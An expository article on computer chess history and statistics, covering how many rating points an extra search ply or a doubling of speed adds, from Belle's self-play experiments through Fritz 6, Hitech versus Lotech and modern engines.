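In a round robin, the rating gap between two versions depends on their results against the other versions as well as on their own match. For example, the match between the seven-ply and five-ply versions is a further check on the gaps between seven and six plies and between six and five. The natural way to combine the results is to find the six ratings that best predict all fifteen scores. Heinz gives the average gain as 217 points per ply, which puts the nine-ply version almost 1,100 points above the four-ply version.

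Some pairings contributed much more than others to the estimate of the average gain. At a steady 217 points per ply, a version should score about 78% against an opponent one ply shallower, 92% against one two plies shallower and 98% against one three plies shallower. Against the nine-ply version, the four-ply version could expect about one draw in 250 games. A 20–0 result in that match was almost certain beforehand, so it provided little information about the size of the gap. The pairings two plies apart were much more useful. Including them reduces the standard error of the average gain to about 24 points, a little over half the ladder's, and narrows the 95% range to roughly 170 to 265 points per ply.

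In games between copies of Belle, the two experiments gave average gains of 246 and 217 rating points per extra ply. These averages are consistent, since each is well within the other's error.

Condon and Thompson compared their ratings with a straight line of 250 points per ply, which they derived from Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling of speed and a branching factor of 5.5. The ratings followed this line from four plies to six, but Condon and Thompson wrote that they grew more slowly than predicted beyond six. Newborn, describing the same results in his 1997 book on Deep Blue, instead placed the departure from the line at ratings above 2000. If each step up to six plies added at least 250 points, the overall average of 217 points per ply means that the steps from six plies to nine averaged no more than about 195.

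This was the first report of diminishing returns in a self-play experiment. Condon and Thompson offered some observations but left any major conclusions to the reader.

### Testing the flattening

Random error could easily produce a bend like this one. If Belle really gained a steady 217 points per ply, its average gain per ply from four plies to six would, in the long run, equal its average gain from six to nine. In a round robin of this size, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 60 points, or somewhat less if the calculation included draws. The experiment could therefore establish flattening with 95% confidence only if the average gain dropped by more than about 115 points per ply, for example from 285 to 170.

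The choice of six plies as the turning point further weakens the test. Condon and Thompson had no reason to expect a change at that depth before they saw the results, and anyone who searches noisy data for a bend will usually find one.

The ladder is a further reason for doubt, because it tested many of the same depths. Its three matches between five and eight plies gave an average gain of about 274 points, which was larger than the gain at shallower depths, whereas the round robin's gain over roughly the same depths was smaller than its gain at shallower ones. In both experiments the machine played opponents of its own kind, so the most likely explanation for the contradiction is that neither had enough games to measure a trend. Heinz reanalysed both and found that the round robin "slightly hinted" at diminishing returns from six plies onwards, but that the results weren't statistically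 significant.

None of this shows that the gain was constant. If the value of a ply had dropped by 60 points above six plies, a round robin of this size would have failed to detect it more than four times in five. The gain should also shrink at some point, because no program can play better than perfectly. Newborn accepted that the curve must eventually level off, and thought the real question was how fast. The limit might have been just above Belle's rating or a thousand points higher, and 300 games couldn't distinguish between those cases.

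### Putting Belle's versions on the human scale

Matches between copies of Belle can show that seven plies is some 200 points better than six, but a claim such as "the gain falls off above 2000" also requires knowing how at least one version rates against people. The natural choice was Belle itself, which had a tournament rating and searched about eight plies.

If the eight-ply version is rated 2200, about the level Belle had reached in American tournaments by 1983, the round robin's average of 217 points per ply gives ratings of about 1330 for the four-ply version, 1770 for the six-ply, 1980 for the seven-ply and 2420 for the nine-ply. On this scale, a rating of 2000 corresponds to a search of just over seven plies.

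A different anchor moves every version's rating up or down by the same amount, so it can't create or remove a bend in the curve. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*, which reproduces a 1982 table of programs and their results on a set of test positions, lists Belle at 2150. In an oral history recorded in 2005, Thompson guessed that Belle's rating had been about 2300 and said that he had never worked for a rating. Raising the anchor from 2150 to 2300 lowers the depth that corresponds to a 2000 rating from 7.3 plies to 6.6.

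Tournament Belle also differed slightly from the fixed-depth versions. According to *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a post on the early discussion network Usenet, the leading programs searched seven or eight plies ahead in the middlegame under tournament conditions, and the depth rose rapidly as pieces were exchanged. A copy of Belle held to eight plies throughout would have lacked that extra depth in the endgame. It was presumably weaker than the machine that earned the rating, so anchoring the scale by treating the two as equal makes all the ratings somewhat too high.

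A more serious problem is that a 200-point advantage in games between two copies of Belle may not translate into 200 points against people. The copies share an evaluation function and its gaps in chess knowledge. The deeper copy searches almost everything the shallower one does, plus another ply, so it can punish the other's tactical mistakes very reliably. A human master makes different mistakes and has chess knowledge that both copies lack. In positions where long-term planning matters most, as Levy had shown in his matches, an extra ply might not help a program much. Heinz calls the size of rating differences in self-play an unresolved question. If self-play exaggerates them, an extra ply was worth less than 217 points against people at every depth, and forecasts that applied Belle's figure to human ratings would have been too optimistic.

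### The brick wall of 1981

Pessimism about the flattening appeared well before Condon and Thompson's chapter. On 25 November 1981, mclure told the net.chess newsgroup about a conversation with John McCarthy, who still disliked the field's turn to brute force. In the same post, mclure agreed that the field had taken that turn and added that the method might recently have "hit a brick wall (according to Thompson)" in playing strength. By mclure's account, Cray Blitz and Belle were barely masters, and perhaps not even that once human masters began to study their games.

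The post's author also expected a computer champion in 25 to 40 years, and reported that Thompson expected one in 25 to 30, between 2006 and 2011. The author thought the machine would combine deep search with a database of tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns, which it would use to discard most of the search tree. Deep Blue won after fifteen and a half years, earlier than either forecast.

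Neither of Thompson's experiments came close to showing a wall, a depth beyond which extra plies add little or no strength. In the ladder, the rating gain per extra ply did not decline. In the round robin, it declined gently at most, and the deepest version was still stronger than the version one ply below.

Thompson may not have meant anything so strong, since the remark survives only second-hand, in a parenthesis. In the 2005 oral history he described the relation between computing power and rating as "asymptotic", meaning that rating would level off towards a limit, but said that Belle had been on the steep part of the curve, where nobody could tell when the levelling off would begin. This fits the data much better than a brick wall does, although he was speaking more than twenty years later, after Deep Blue had won. He also remembered estimating that a search of 12 or 13 plies would be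 world class, which implies that he expected further plies to keep helping.

He might also have been thinking about the speed needed to search deeper. Belle searched 160,000 positions per second. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper in the same time would require 880,000 positions per second, and two plies would require 4.8 million. Deep Thought, at the end of the decade, searched about 750,000. To somebody building a machine in 1981, the next ply could well have seemed out of reach, even if it was worth as many rating points as the last one.

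Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions a machine must search, so a steady gain per ply can look like a declining one when rating is plotted against speed. Suppose that every ply is worth exactly 250 points. Raising a machine's speed from 10,000 positions per second to 160,000 then adds about 400 points, while raising it by another 150,000, to 310,000, adds only about 100. The curve flattens sharply, although the value of a ply hasn't changed. To see whether returns are really diminishing, a researcher has to plot rating against depth or the logarithm of speed.

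Predictions of when a machine would reach a champion's level depended heavily on whether the gain per ply stayed constant or shrank. A machine rated 2200 was about 600 points below a champion rated 2800. At 250 points per ply, it needed 2.4 more plies and about 60 times the speed. If the gain fell to an average of 150 points, it needed four more plies and about 900 times the speed. Belle's 400 games were too few to show whether the gain was constant or shrinking.

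## Rating points per doubling of computer speed

Matches between copies of one program searching to different depths show how many rating points an extra ply adds. To predict ratings from projected computer speeds, a forecaster needs p, the number of rating points a program gains when it runs twice as fast. The usual figure in the 1980s was 100, which came from Monty Newborn. Thompson still quoted it in his 2005 oral history as the rate for programs of Belle's time.

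### Newborn's 100 points

Newborn derived the figure by comparing how many positions different programs searched with their tournament ratings. Heinz traces this work to a 1978 conference paper and a 1979 survey. If Newborn's rule holds, ratings plotted against the logarithm of the number of positions searched form a straight line.

The data behind the rule covered a narrow range of search depths. Condon and Thompson, who cited the rule in 1983, wrote that the programs Newborn had observed searched between four and six plies. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching two plies deeper requires about 30 times the speed, or about five doublings. On the scale anchored to Belle's tournament rating, four and six plies correspond to ratings of about 1330 and 1770. The rule therefore described programs improving from the level of an average tournament player to that of a strong club player. Belle,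 which searched eight plies, was already outside this range.

Because the programs differed in more than speed, the rule may also misstate what a doubling is worth. Suppose a program's rating is

R = a × log₂ N + k

where N is the number of positions it searches, a is the true value of a doubling, and k covers everything else that affects its play. A least-squares line through several such programs has the slope

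a + cov(k, log₂ N) / var(log₂ N)

where cov and var are the covariance and variance across the programs. The slope equals a only if k is unrelated to speed. If the teams with the fastest computers also wrote the best evaluation functions, the slope is too steep. For example, if one program searches 16 times as many positions as another and has a rating 400 points higher, the line gives 100 points per doubling. If better chess knowledge accounts for 100 of those points, a doubling is really worth only 75. The error can also go the other way, because chess knowledge takes time to compute. A program with an elaborate evaluation function searches fewer positions, which makes speed look less valuable than it is.

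A self-play experiment avoids this problem by holding k fixed. The advantage of Newborn's method was that his ratings came from tournaments, so they were closer to the human scale that forecasters wanted to use. Belle's averages of 246 and 217 points per ply convert to 100 and 88 points per doubling, so the two methods roughly agreed. This is mildly reassuring, but it could be a coincidence if self-play exaggerates rating differences and Newborn's faster programs were also better written.

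In 1985, Newborn published a separate hypothesis about playing strength in the *ICCA Journal*, the computer chess association's quarterly. He assumed that when a program changes its choice of move after searching a ply deeper, the new move is generally better than the old one. The frequency of such changes should indicate how much an extra ply helps, without anyone playing a game. Newborn had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded when its choice changed. Heinz notes that the results correlated closely with Thompson's self-play results. The method reached two plies deeper than Thompson's matches had, but converting a count of changed moves into rating points requires calibration against actual games, so the method didn't provide an independent check on the figure of 100.

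### Converting plies into doublings

An extra ply takes log₂ b doublings of speed, where b is the effective branching factor. If a doubling is worth p points, a ply is therefore worth

P = p × log₂ b

With b = 5.5, log₂ b is 2.46, so 100 points per doubling equals 246 points per ply, which Condon and Thompson rounded to 250.

The table shows how the conversion changes with b. The fourth column is calculated from the 217 points per ply in Belle's round robin. The last column gives the speedup a program would need, at that rate, to gain 600 points, the gap between a 2200 machine and a 2800 champion.

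| Branching factor | Doublings per ply | Points per ply, at 100 per doubling | Points per doubling, at 217 per ply | Speed-up needed for 600 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 200 | 109 | 46 times |
| 5 | 2.32 | 232 | 93 | 86 times |
| 5.5 | 2.46 | 246 | 88 | 111 times |
| 6 | 2.58 | 258 | 84 | 142 times |

The branching factor b matters only if the measurement is in plies and the forecast is in speed, or the reverse. Newborn measured points per doubling directly, so forecasters could apply his figure to a projection of computer speed without knowing b. Those who started from Belle's depth matches did need b. Raising it from 4 to 6 triples the required speed-up, which adds 1.6 doublings, or about three years if speed doubles every two years.

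The uncertainty in the value of a ply was more serious. The results of Belle's round robin were consistent with anything from about 170 to 265 points per ply. With b fixed at 5.5, gaining 600 points takes about 410 times the speed at the lower figure and about 47 times at the higher one. A programmer could narrow down b in an afternoon by timing searches to successive depths, but narrowing down P took months of games.

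### TECH

James Gillogly had started measuring the effect of speed even earlier, with a program he designed for the purpose. His 1972 article, *The technology chess program*, describes TECH as a brute-force searcher that counted only material at the end of each line. It used a little positional analysis only to choose between first moves that tied on material. Gillogly proposed TECH as a benchmark because such a simple program would improve as computers did. If a more sophisticated program couldn't beat it on similar hardware, that program's chess knowledge wasn't contributing much.

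James Gillogly's 1978 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon plotted playing strength against what he called machine power, on a logarithmic scale. Heinz regards this "technology curve" and Newborn's independent work of the same year as the two earliest attempts to model the relationship between computing power and strength.

TECH gained far more from extra time than Newborn's rule predicts. Gillogly (1981), in *Limitations of brute-force programs*, a message to the net.chess newsgroup, recalled that an extra half hour on the clock was worth another 80 USCF points. He gave time controls of 50 moves in 120, 150 and 180 minutes. Going from 120 to 150 minutes is about a third of a doubling, so 80 points for that step means about 250 points per doubling. His wording is slightly ambiguous, but if the 80 points were for the whole hour, a doubling would still be worth about 137.

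TECH played in the USCF's class D, which runs from 1200 to 1399. Simple losses of material often decide games at that level, and material was the one thing TECH could evaluate, so it isn't surprising that a little more search helped a lot. Gillogly also described the gain as linear in time, a much stronger claim than Newborn's. If every extra half hour added 80 points, going from two hours to four would add 320 and going from four to eight would add 640. But Gillogly expected the gains to start "topping out" a few rating classes higher.

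In the same message he estimated that the theoretical limit for TECH was about 13 plies, using some 400,000 processors in parallel. Beyond that, as he remembered it, signal travel time between processors would have become an obstacle. TECH needed 25 times the speed to search two plies deeper, which gives a branching factor of 5. If the processors wasted no work, 400,000 of them would provide 18.6 doublings, or eight extra plies. A 1300 program would then reach about 3160 at 100 points per doubling, or about 5950 at 250 points, a rating that no player or program has come near. Gillogly said he had no good estimate of the rating at that depth.

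### Hitech against Lotech

In 1990 Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling published an experiment on how chess knowledge affects the value of search. They compared their machine Hitech with Lotech, which was Hitech with much of its chess knowledge removed. Each ran at six search depths, from four to nine plies, making 12 versions in all. Every version played a 16-game match against every other, which made 66 matches, for the total of 1,056 games that Heinz reports.

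Hitech gained an average of 195 points per ply and Lotech 232. With a branching factor of 5.5, that is about 79 and 94 points per doubling of speed. Lotech's larger gain makes sense because a good evaluation function can identify a weak pawn before it is lost, whereas a program without that knowledge has to search deep enough to find the capture. Extra depth therefore helps a program with less chess knowledge more. TECH, which had less than either, fits the same pattern.

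The evidence is weak, though. A rating difference estimated from a single 16-game match with a 75% score has a standard error of about 100 points. Averaging over a round robin reduces this error considerably, but a 37-point difference is still hard to detect, and Heinz found that the experiment's results weren't statistically significant.

Berliner and his colleagues wrote in their abstract, which Regan quotes, that projected gains had repeatedly turned out too high, and that a sufficiently large knowledge gap "cannot be overcome by small increments in searching depth". Their average figures don't obviously support the second claim. At 232 points per ply, one extra ply would more than make up for missing knowledge worth 200 points. The claim seems to hold only if the knowledge gap is very large or the gain per ply shrinks at greater depths. Heinz describes only possible signs of shrinkage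 from six plies onwards, with no clear trend after that.

Two other teams measured the effect of a doubling directly, without converting from plies. A. Szabo and B. Szabo had their program TechMate play 6,882 games against itself on two Atari ST home computers, with more time for one side. They found an average gain of 156 points per doubling. The gain appeared to fall slightly at longer thinking times, but their matches ranged from 32 to 1,367 games, and they played too few slow games to be sure.

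Peter Mysliwietz varied speed by running his parallel program Zugzwang on different numbers of processors. He tested nine successive steps, each roughly a doubling of speed, with 50 games per step, and the average gain was 109 points per step. By the usual formula, the standard error is about 52 points for each step but only about 17 for the average of all nine. Zugzwang therefore probably gained between 75 and 145 points per doubling, and Mysliwietz saw no decline in this gain over a 500-fold increase in speed.

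| Program | Published | What the experimenters varied | Points per ply | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, one-ply steps | 1982 | Depth | 246 | 100 |
| Belle, round robin | 1983 | Depth | 217 | 88 |
| TechMate | 1988 | Time | — | 156 |
| Hitech | 1990 | Depth | 195 | 79 |
| Lotech | 1990 | Depth | 232 | 94 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Processors | — | 109 |

For the experiments that varied depth, the last column assumes a branching factor of 5.5.

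### Why the coefficient differs between programs

Some of the spread between 79 and 156 is due to chance, but there is no reason to expect every program to have the same coefficient. Rearranging the conversion gives p = P / log₂ b. P depends on the chess knowledge already in the evaluation function, the program's strength and its opponents, while the branching factor b depends on how the program searches. If better move ordering reduces b from 6 to 5, each doubling of speed adds 11% more rating points, even with the same hardware and chess knowledge.

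Forecasters wanted to predict the strength of the machine that would eventually play the champion. It would have a different evaluation function and search from Belle's, and probably different designers. Forecasters who applied Belle's rating gain per doubling to that machine had to assume that it would respond to speed in the same way.

Extending the straight lines for Hitech and Lotech eventually makes Lotech the stronger program. If Lotech were 200 points weaker at four plies, a figure chosen only for illustration, and kept gaining 37 points more per ply than Hitech, it would catch up between nine and ten plies. It's hard to see why removing useful chess knowledge should make a deep-searching program better. Unless the measured difference in gains per ply was just noise, at least one of the lines has to bend, so even an accurate coefficient is reliable only near the depths where it was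 measured.

### Later engines

Estimates published after Deep Blue's win are mostly lower than Newborn's. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed* (Nerici, 2003) is a reply in a discussion of why the Swedish ratings implied a much smaller gain per doubling than Thompson's experiments. Another participant had suggested that a doubling might be worth less on faster hardware. Nerici added that Thompson's figures came from self-play, which he thought likely to produce large improvements. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing two averages can't distinguish between them.

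*The New Chess World Champion* (2014), a blog post, reports that people estimated the gain at 50 points per doubling ten years earlier and closer to 30 by 2014. It also checks the 50-point figure. If speed doubled every two years, there were nine doublings in the roughly 18 years after Kasparov's defeat. At 50 points each, they would raise a player of Kasparov's strength by 450 points to about 3300, roughly the rating of the best engine in 2014. The post acknowledges that better algorithms also contributed to the gains. If so, the check has the same flaw as Newborn's comparison, because it divides the whole improvement by the number of hardware doublings.

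Programs also changed how they searched. In *Computer Chess Strength*, forum user jack512 asked in 2015 or later whether the 100-point rule still held. Robert Hyatt replied that an extra ply was now worth only about 50 points but often took less than a doubling of time, so a doubling still gained 50 to 70 points, on a decreasing scale. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, similarly recalled that branching factors had been 3 to 4 twenty years earlier and had since fallen to between 1.5 and 2.

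These figures are fairly consistent. With a branching factor of 2, a doubling adds exactly one ply, worth 50 points by Hyatt's estimate. With a branching factor of 1.5, it adds 1.7 plies, worth 85 points. For Belle, a doubling added only 0.4 of a ply, but each ply was worth more than 200 points. The value of a ply later fell to about a quarter of that, while the number of plies per doubling rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4. These changes partly cancelled out, so the points per doubling fell much less than the points per ply, which nobody using Newborn's rule in 1980 could have foreseen.

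The measured gain per doubling also depends heavily on how many positions the engine was searching before the doubling. When copies of Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, played each other, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move gained 303 points. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 gained 156, and going from two million to four million gained 79, just over a quarter of the first figure.

Some newer engines replace the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network and expand the search tree mainly along the moves that look most promising. The developer of one small engine of this kind recently reported a gain of about 55 points for each doubling of search beyond 800 simulated lines per move, with no sign of stopping at 16 times that amount. This is close to Hyatt's range, although he was describing engines that search quite differently.

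### Dividing the gains between hardware and software

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best rating on the Swedish list each year from 1984 to 2018 and treats the trend as a straight line. The largest departure it discusses is a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress.

Some programs on the Swedish list moved from a 1200 MHz Athlon computer to a 2.4 GHz machine with the four-core Q6600 processor and more memory at the same time as a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* separates the effects of the two changes in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. Two other rating lists hadn't changed their hardware at the time but also jumped, so Rybka must have been a real improvement. The Swedish jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, and the average program on the Swedish list also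 gained about 120 points. Grace concluded that both the hardware and the software had produced large jumps.

Those 120 points give a rough estimate of the rating gain per doubling of speed. If a program used only one core, its speed doubled with the clock speed, so a doubling was worth 120 points. If it used all four, and each doubling of cores made it 60–65% faster, as *The New Chess World Champion* suggests was typical, its speed rose about fivefold, so a doubling was worth about 50 points. Both estimates are probably too high, because the newer chip also did more work in each clock cycle.

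Even with perfect data, there may be no single figure for hardware's share of a rating gain. Suppose that computers double in speed six times, an old engine gains 30 points per doubling, a new engine gains 60, and the new engine on the new computer is 660 points better than the old engine on the old one. If the old engine moves to the new computer before being replaced, the hardware adds 180 points, or 27% of the improvement. If the new engine replaces it first, the engine adds 300 points and the hardware then adds 360, or 55%. The shares depend on the order because the new engine gains more from each doubling. A fair account would give the ratings of both engines on both computers.

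Regan describes a 2014 test that compared gains from software and hardware without assuming a number of rating points per doubling. A then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster. The software improvements therefore added more strength than the old engine gained from a 50-fold speed-up, or 5.6 doublings. If computer speed doubled every two years, the decade brought only five doublings, so faster computers would have added less to the old engine's strength than better programming did.

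The comparison covers only the decade up to 2014, but a longer one gives a similar result. Belle searched about 29 million positions in three minutes and had a rating of about 2200. In the self-play tests, Houdini 3 had an estimated rating of about 2300 when it searched 32,000 positions per move, some 900 times fewer. The two ratings come from different pools, and a chain of self-play matches is a rough way to estimate the second, so the factor of 900 could be far off. However, the error would have to be very large for the two programs to be equally efficient.

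According to another estimate, from 2020, the oldest home computer that could run Stockfish 8, a chess engine released in 2016, at Kasparov's level had a 486 processor of a type on sale in 1994. By this estimate, ordinary computers were fast enough three years before Deep Blue won with specialised hardware, but they lacked a good enough program.

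## Whether each further ply adds less strength

Belle played too few games to show whether an extra ply added less strength at greater depths. Thompson had also tested only up to nine plies, and any machine that could challenge the champion would probably search deeper than that.

Later researchers used two methods to test whether each further ply adds less strength. Some repeated Thompson's matches between copies of one program, with more games or deeper searches. Others followed Newborn's 1985 approach and counted how often an extra ply changed a program's choice of move.

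### Self-play up to nine plies

In 1996 Jonathan Schaeffer repeated Thompson's ladder with his program Phoenix, playing 20 games per match at depths from three to nine plies. An extra ply gained 228 rating points on average. Heinz notes that the result of the match between nine and eight plies could be a sign of diminishing returns, but one short match at the greatest depth tested is weak evidence.

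A year later, a group that included Schaeffer tested The Turk, a program by two students at the University of Alberta, over the same depths. Each match had 80 games, for a total of 480, and the average gain was around 200 points per ply. From six plies onwards, the deeper version's scoring rate rose with depth, but the standard error for a match of this length is about 45 points, so a small rise or fall would mean little.

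Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) nevertheless concluded in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that each further ply adds less strength. Gains from extra depth shrank in Othello and checkers, and they thought the same was true of chess. In their view, the effect didn't show in chess because programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors, and because self-play games were unusually long.

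In a simple model, the benefit of an extra ply on each move can halve while the match score hardly changes. Suppose a game lasts 80 moves, and on each move the shallower program has a fixed chance of making a losing mistake that the deeper one can exploit. If that chance is 5%, it makes at least one such mistake in 98% of games, and if the chance is 2.5%, it still does so in 87%. The share falls quickly only when mistakes become rare, reaching 55% at a 1% chance.

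To look beyond the match scores, Junghanns and colleagues also plotted results after 10 to 50 moves and counted how often an extra ply changed the program's move, with separate counts for changes of different sizes. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) called the apparent straight line in chess misleading for similar reasons. Heinz wasn't convinced that this evidence would survive rigorous statistical testing. The explanation is plausible, but it made the claim that each further ply adds less strength difficult to refute with self-play at those depths, since a constant match score no longer counted against it.

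### Fritz 6 and a measurable decline

Heinz ran the first self-play experiment with enough games to determine whether each further ply adds less strength for one program. He ran Fritz 6, a commercial program, on ordinary PCs over several months from December 1999. It played seven matches against itself with one side searching one ply deeper, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven. Each match had between 1,050 and 3,000 games, for a total of 14,650.

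Both sides used the same settings and opening library, with learning switched off, and played each opening twice, once with each colour. Heinz also played 2,500 games between identical eight-ply versions to check that the library didn't favour one colour. White scored 51.4%, so the openings were close to fair.

| Plies | Won by deeper version | Drawn | Lost | Score | Gain in points | Gain if draws are ignored |
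|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 | 191 |

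The gain from an extra ply fell by almost half, from 159 points to 84. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that the plies from the ninth onwards added less than the sixth and seventh. His test did not rule out a constant gain from eight plies to twelve, though he thought this very unlikely.

His test was too cautious, because it treated each draw as half a win and half a loss. For a match with a share W of wins, a share D of draws and a scoring rate w, the variance of a single game's result is

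W + D/4 − w²

For twelve plies against eleven, the variance of a game's score is 0.105 when draws are counted, compared with 0.236 from the formula without draws, w × (1 − w). This lowers the standard error of the match score from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0. The drop from 66.4% for nine plies against eight to 61.9% for twelve against eleven is then almost four standard errors, so the gain was still shrinking above eight plies. Haworth recalculated the confidence levels in a later note and also found them higher than Heinz had claimed.

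The earlier experiments could easily have missed a decline of this size. Between the first match and the match at nine plies, Fritz's score fell by only five percentage points. With 80 games per match, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about seven points, or somewhat less allowing for draws. With 20 games per match, it is about twice that. The seemingly straight lines for Phoenix and The Turk are therefore compatible with a decline as steep as Fritz's.

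The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* records the objection that an extra ply is a smaller relative advantage at greater depths. Six plies is 20% deeper than five, so the fair comparison is with twelve plies against ten. Fritz's last two gains add up to 185 points for the step from ten to twelve, more than the 159 for the step from five to six, so by this standard the returns didn't diminish. But searching deeper required faster computers, and two more plies required far more speed than one, so the value of a single ply was the right measure for forecasters.

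### Draws and rating gaps

Most of the decline in Fritz's gains came from an increase in draws. The deeper version lost about one game in nine at nearly every depth, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% of games as draws replaced them. With draws left out, as in the last column of the table, the gain fell by about a quarter instead of almost half.

Frequent draws pull both players' scores towards 50% and shrink the rating gap. Suppose the stronger player always wins 80% of the games that have a winner. If 30% of all games are draws, the stronger player scores 71%, which is a gap of 156 points. The gap falls to 108 points if half the games are draws, and to 21 points if 90% are.

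As Regan notes, almost everybody believes that chess is a draw with best play from both sides. If so, the rating gain from an extra ply must eventually approach zero, even if deeper search keeps finding better moves, because two programs that play nearly perfectly will draw nearly every game. How soon this happens depends on how often the weaker side can hold a draw. The early experiments with Belle could hardly have revealed that, because they were run at lower levels of play.

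Draws also affect how likely the higher-rated player is to win a short match. At the win, draw and loss rates Fritz produced with twelve plies against eleven, the deeper version would win a six-game match about 73% of the time, lose it 11% of the time and otherwise tie. A player with the same 61.9% score but no draws would win only 58% of such matches and lose 15%. A machine that rarely lost could therefore be a strong favourite in a short match even with a fairly small rating lead.

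### How often a deeper search changes the move

Counting how often a deeper search changes the program's move takes much less computation than playing thousands of games, so researchers could search deeper than the 11 plies Newborn had reached with Belle. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn used Hyatt's program Crafty to search 347 positions to 14 plies. The share of positions where the move changed hardly fell between 9 and 14 plies, staying at about 15% to 17%.

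Heinz repeated the study with his own program, DarkThought, on 343 of the positions, after removing duplicates, and recorded more about each change of best move. Heinz's *Experimental Results* uses B(i) for the best move after the search to depth i, and counts a change when B(i) differs from B(i − 1). A change is "fresh" if B(i) had never been the best move at any shallower depth. Often the program instead returned to the move it had chosen two plies earlier, because searches to odd and even depths tend to favour different moves.

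Heinz (1999) reports that at 11 to 14 plies, the two programs still changed their choice of best move in 16% of searches on average, and 30% to 50% of all changes were to moves that no shallower search had chosen. The only hint of a decline was DarkThought's drop to 13.7% at 14 plies. On 343 positions, 16% is 55 changes and 13.7% is 47, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Heinz later searched to 16 plies with DarkThought, the rate was still about 15%.

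In *The law of diminishing returns*, Schröder (2002) reported that Rebel found a new best move less than 2% of the time from 16 plies onwards. The contrast with DarkThought may come partly from the positions. Heinz searched every position to the same depth, whereas Schröder counted whatever depths Rebel reached, and a program reaches 16 plies most often when few pieces are left or most moves are forced. Guid and Bratko later tested Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline depended on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function, so one program's rate on one set of positions can't be generalized to all programs.

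Even if each further ply changed a program's move equally often, it wouldn't necessarily add the same strength. At a rate of 16% per move, a program would choose differently from its shallower copy about ten times in a game of 65 moves, the typical length of Fritz's games. Some of those choices would win or save the game, while others would replace a good move with one just as good, but both kinds count equally toward the rate. If the changes at greater depths mattered less, the rate could stay at 16% while the rating gain fell. Something like this may explain why the rates for Crafty and DarkThought didn't decline while Fritz's match scores did.

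### Copies and other opponents

Neither method involves a human opponent, so neither could settle the doubt about Belle's figures, which is that an extra ply may add less strength against people than against a copy of the same program.

Berliner's experiment with Hitech and Lotech can be used to check whether each further ply adds less strength, because each version played both its own copies and versions of the other program. Lotech kept Hitech's scoring of material, central pieces and pawn structure but lacked its knowledge of king safety and other details. Hyatt posted the full table of results in Arsenault's newsgroup discussion. A few entries are mistyped, but they can be corrected from the opponents' scores and the row totals.

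| Lotech's extra depth | Score against Lotech | Rating gap | Score against Hitech | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 21% | −232 |
| 1 ply | 85% | +301 | 34% | −117 |
| 2 plies | 95% | +523 | 59% | +60 |
| 3 plies | 100% | — | 72% | +163 |

Lotech gained 301 rating points from one extra ply against copies of itself. Against Hitech, three extra plies took it from 232 points behind to 163 ahead, an average gain of only 132 points per ply. When Hitech searched one ply deeper than Lotech, it scored 78 out of 80, which implies a gain of about 400 rating points over its result at equal depth. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two lost game points.

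Fitting a single value per ply to all 36 matches between Hitech and Lotech gives about 175 points. The same calculation for matches between copies of the same program gives about 290 for Lotech and 235 for Hitech. The published averages of 232 and 195 lie in between, as expected if they combined both kinds of match. Each match had only sixteen games, but there were enough matches that chance would not easily produce so large a difference. This suggests that self-play exaggerated the value of a ply by roughly 45%.

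The head-to-head results also show no sign of Lotech catching up with Hitech as both search deeper, although the published averages seemed, oddly, to imply that it eventually would. At equal depth, Hitech scored 75% from four to six plies and 83% from seven to nine.

Hitech and Lotech were still closely related programs, so a ply could be worth more or less than 175 points against people. A forum user called Komputer Korner (1998) claimed, without offering data, that games between computers exaggerate the effect of faster hardware and that the real test would be games against people at tournament speed.

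For a forecaster starting from Belle, exaggerated gains from self-play mattered more than a gradual decline in the value of each ply. At a constant 217 points per ply, gaining 600 points takes about 110 times the speed. If each new ply is worth 10% less than the last, roughly the rate at which Fritz's gains shrank, it takes about 190 times the speed, which is less than one extra doubling. But if self-play exaggerates the value of every ply by 45%, each ply is worth about 150 points and the same gain takes about 950 times the speed. That is three extra doublings, or six years if speed doubles every two years.

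### What counts as a ply

Hyatt gave jack512 a modern figure of about 50 points per ply, a fifth of the 250 that Condon and Thompson expected, but much of the difference comes from a change in what programmers count as a ply.

Regan calls a search *sound* for a given depth if no position it skipped within that depth could change the result. Belle's full-width search was sound. Search extensions don't affect soundness, since they only add positions. Later programmers had to give up some soundness to bring the branching factor well below 6.

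One method, *late move reduction*, searches to full depth only the few moves that ranked highest in the previous round of search. An engine that reports a depth of 20 plies may have searched most moves only half as deep. Each ply therefore takes much less computation but is also less reliable, since the engine can miss a strong move that looked weak at first. Hyatt likewise described the method as adding both depth and inaccuracy.

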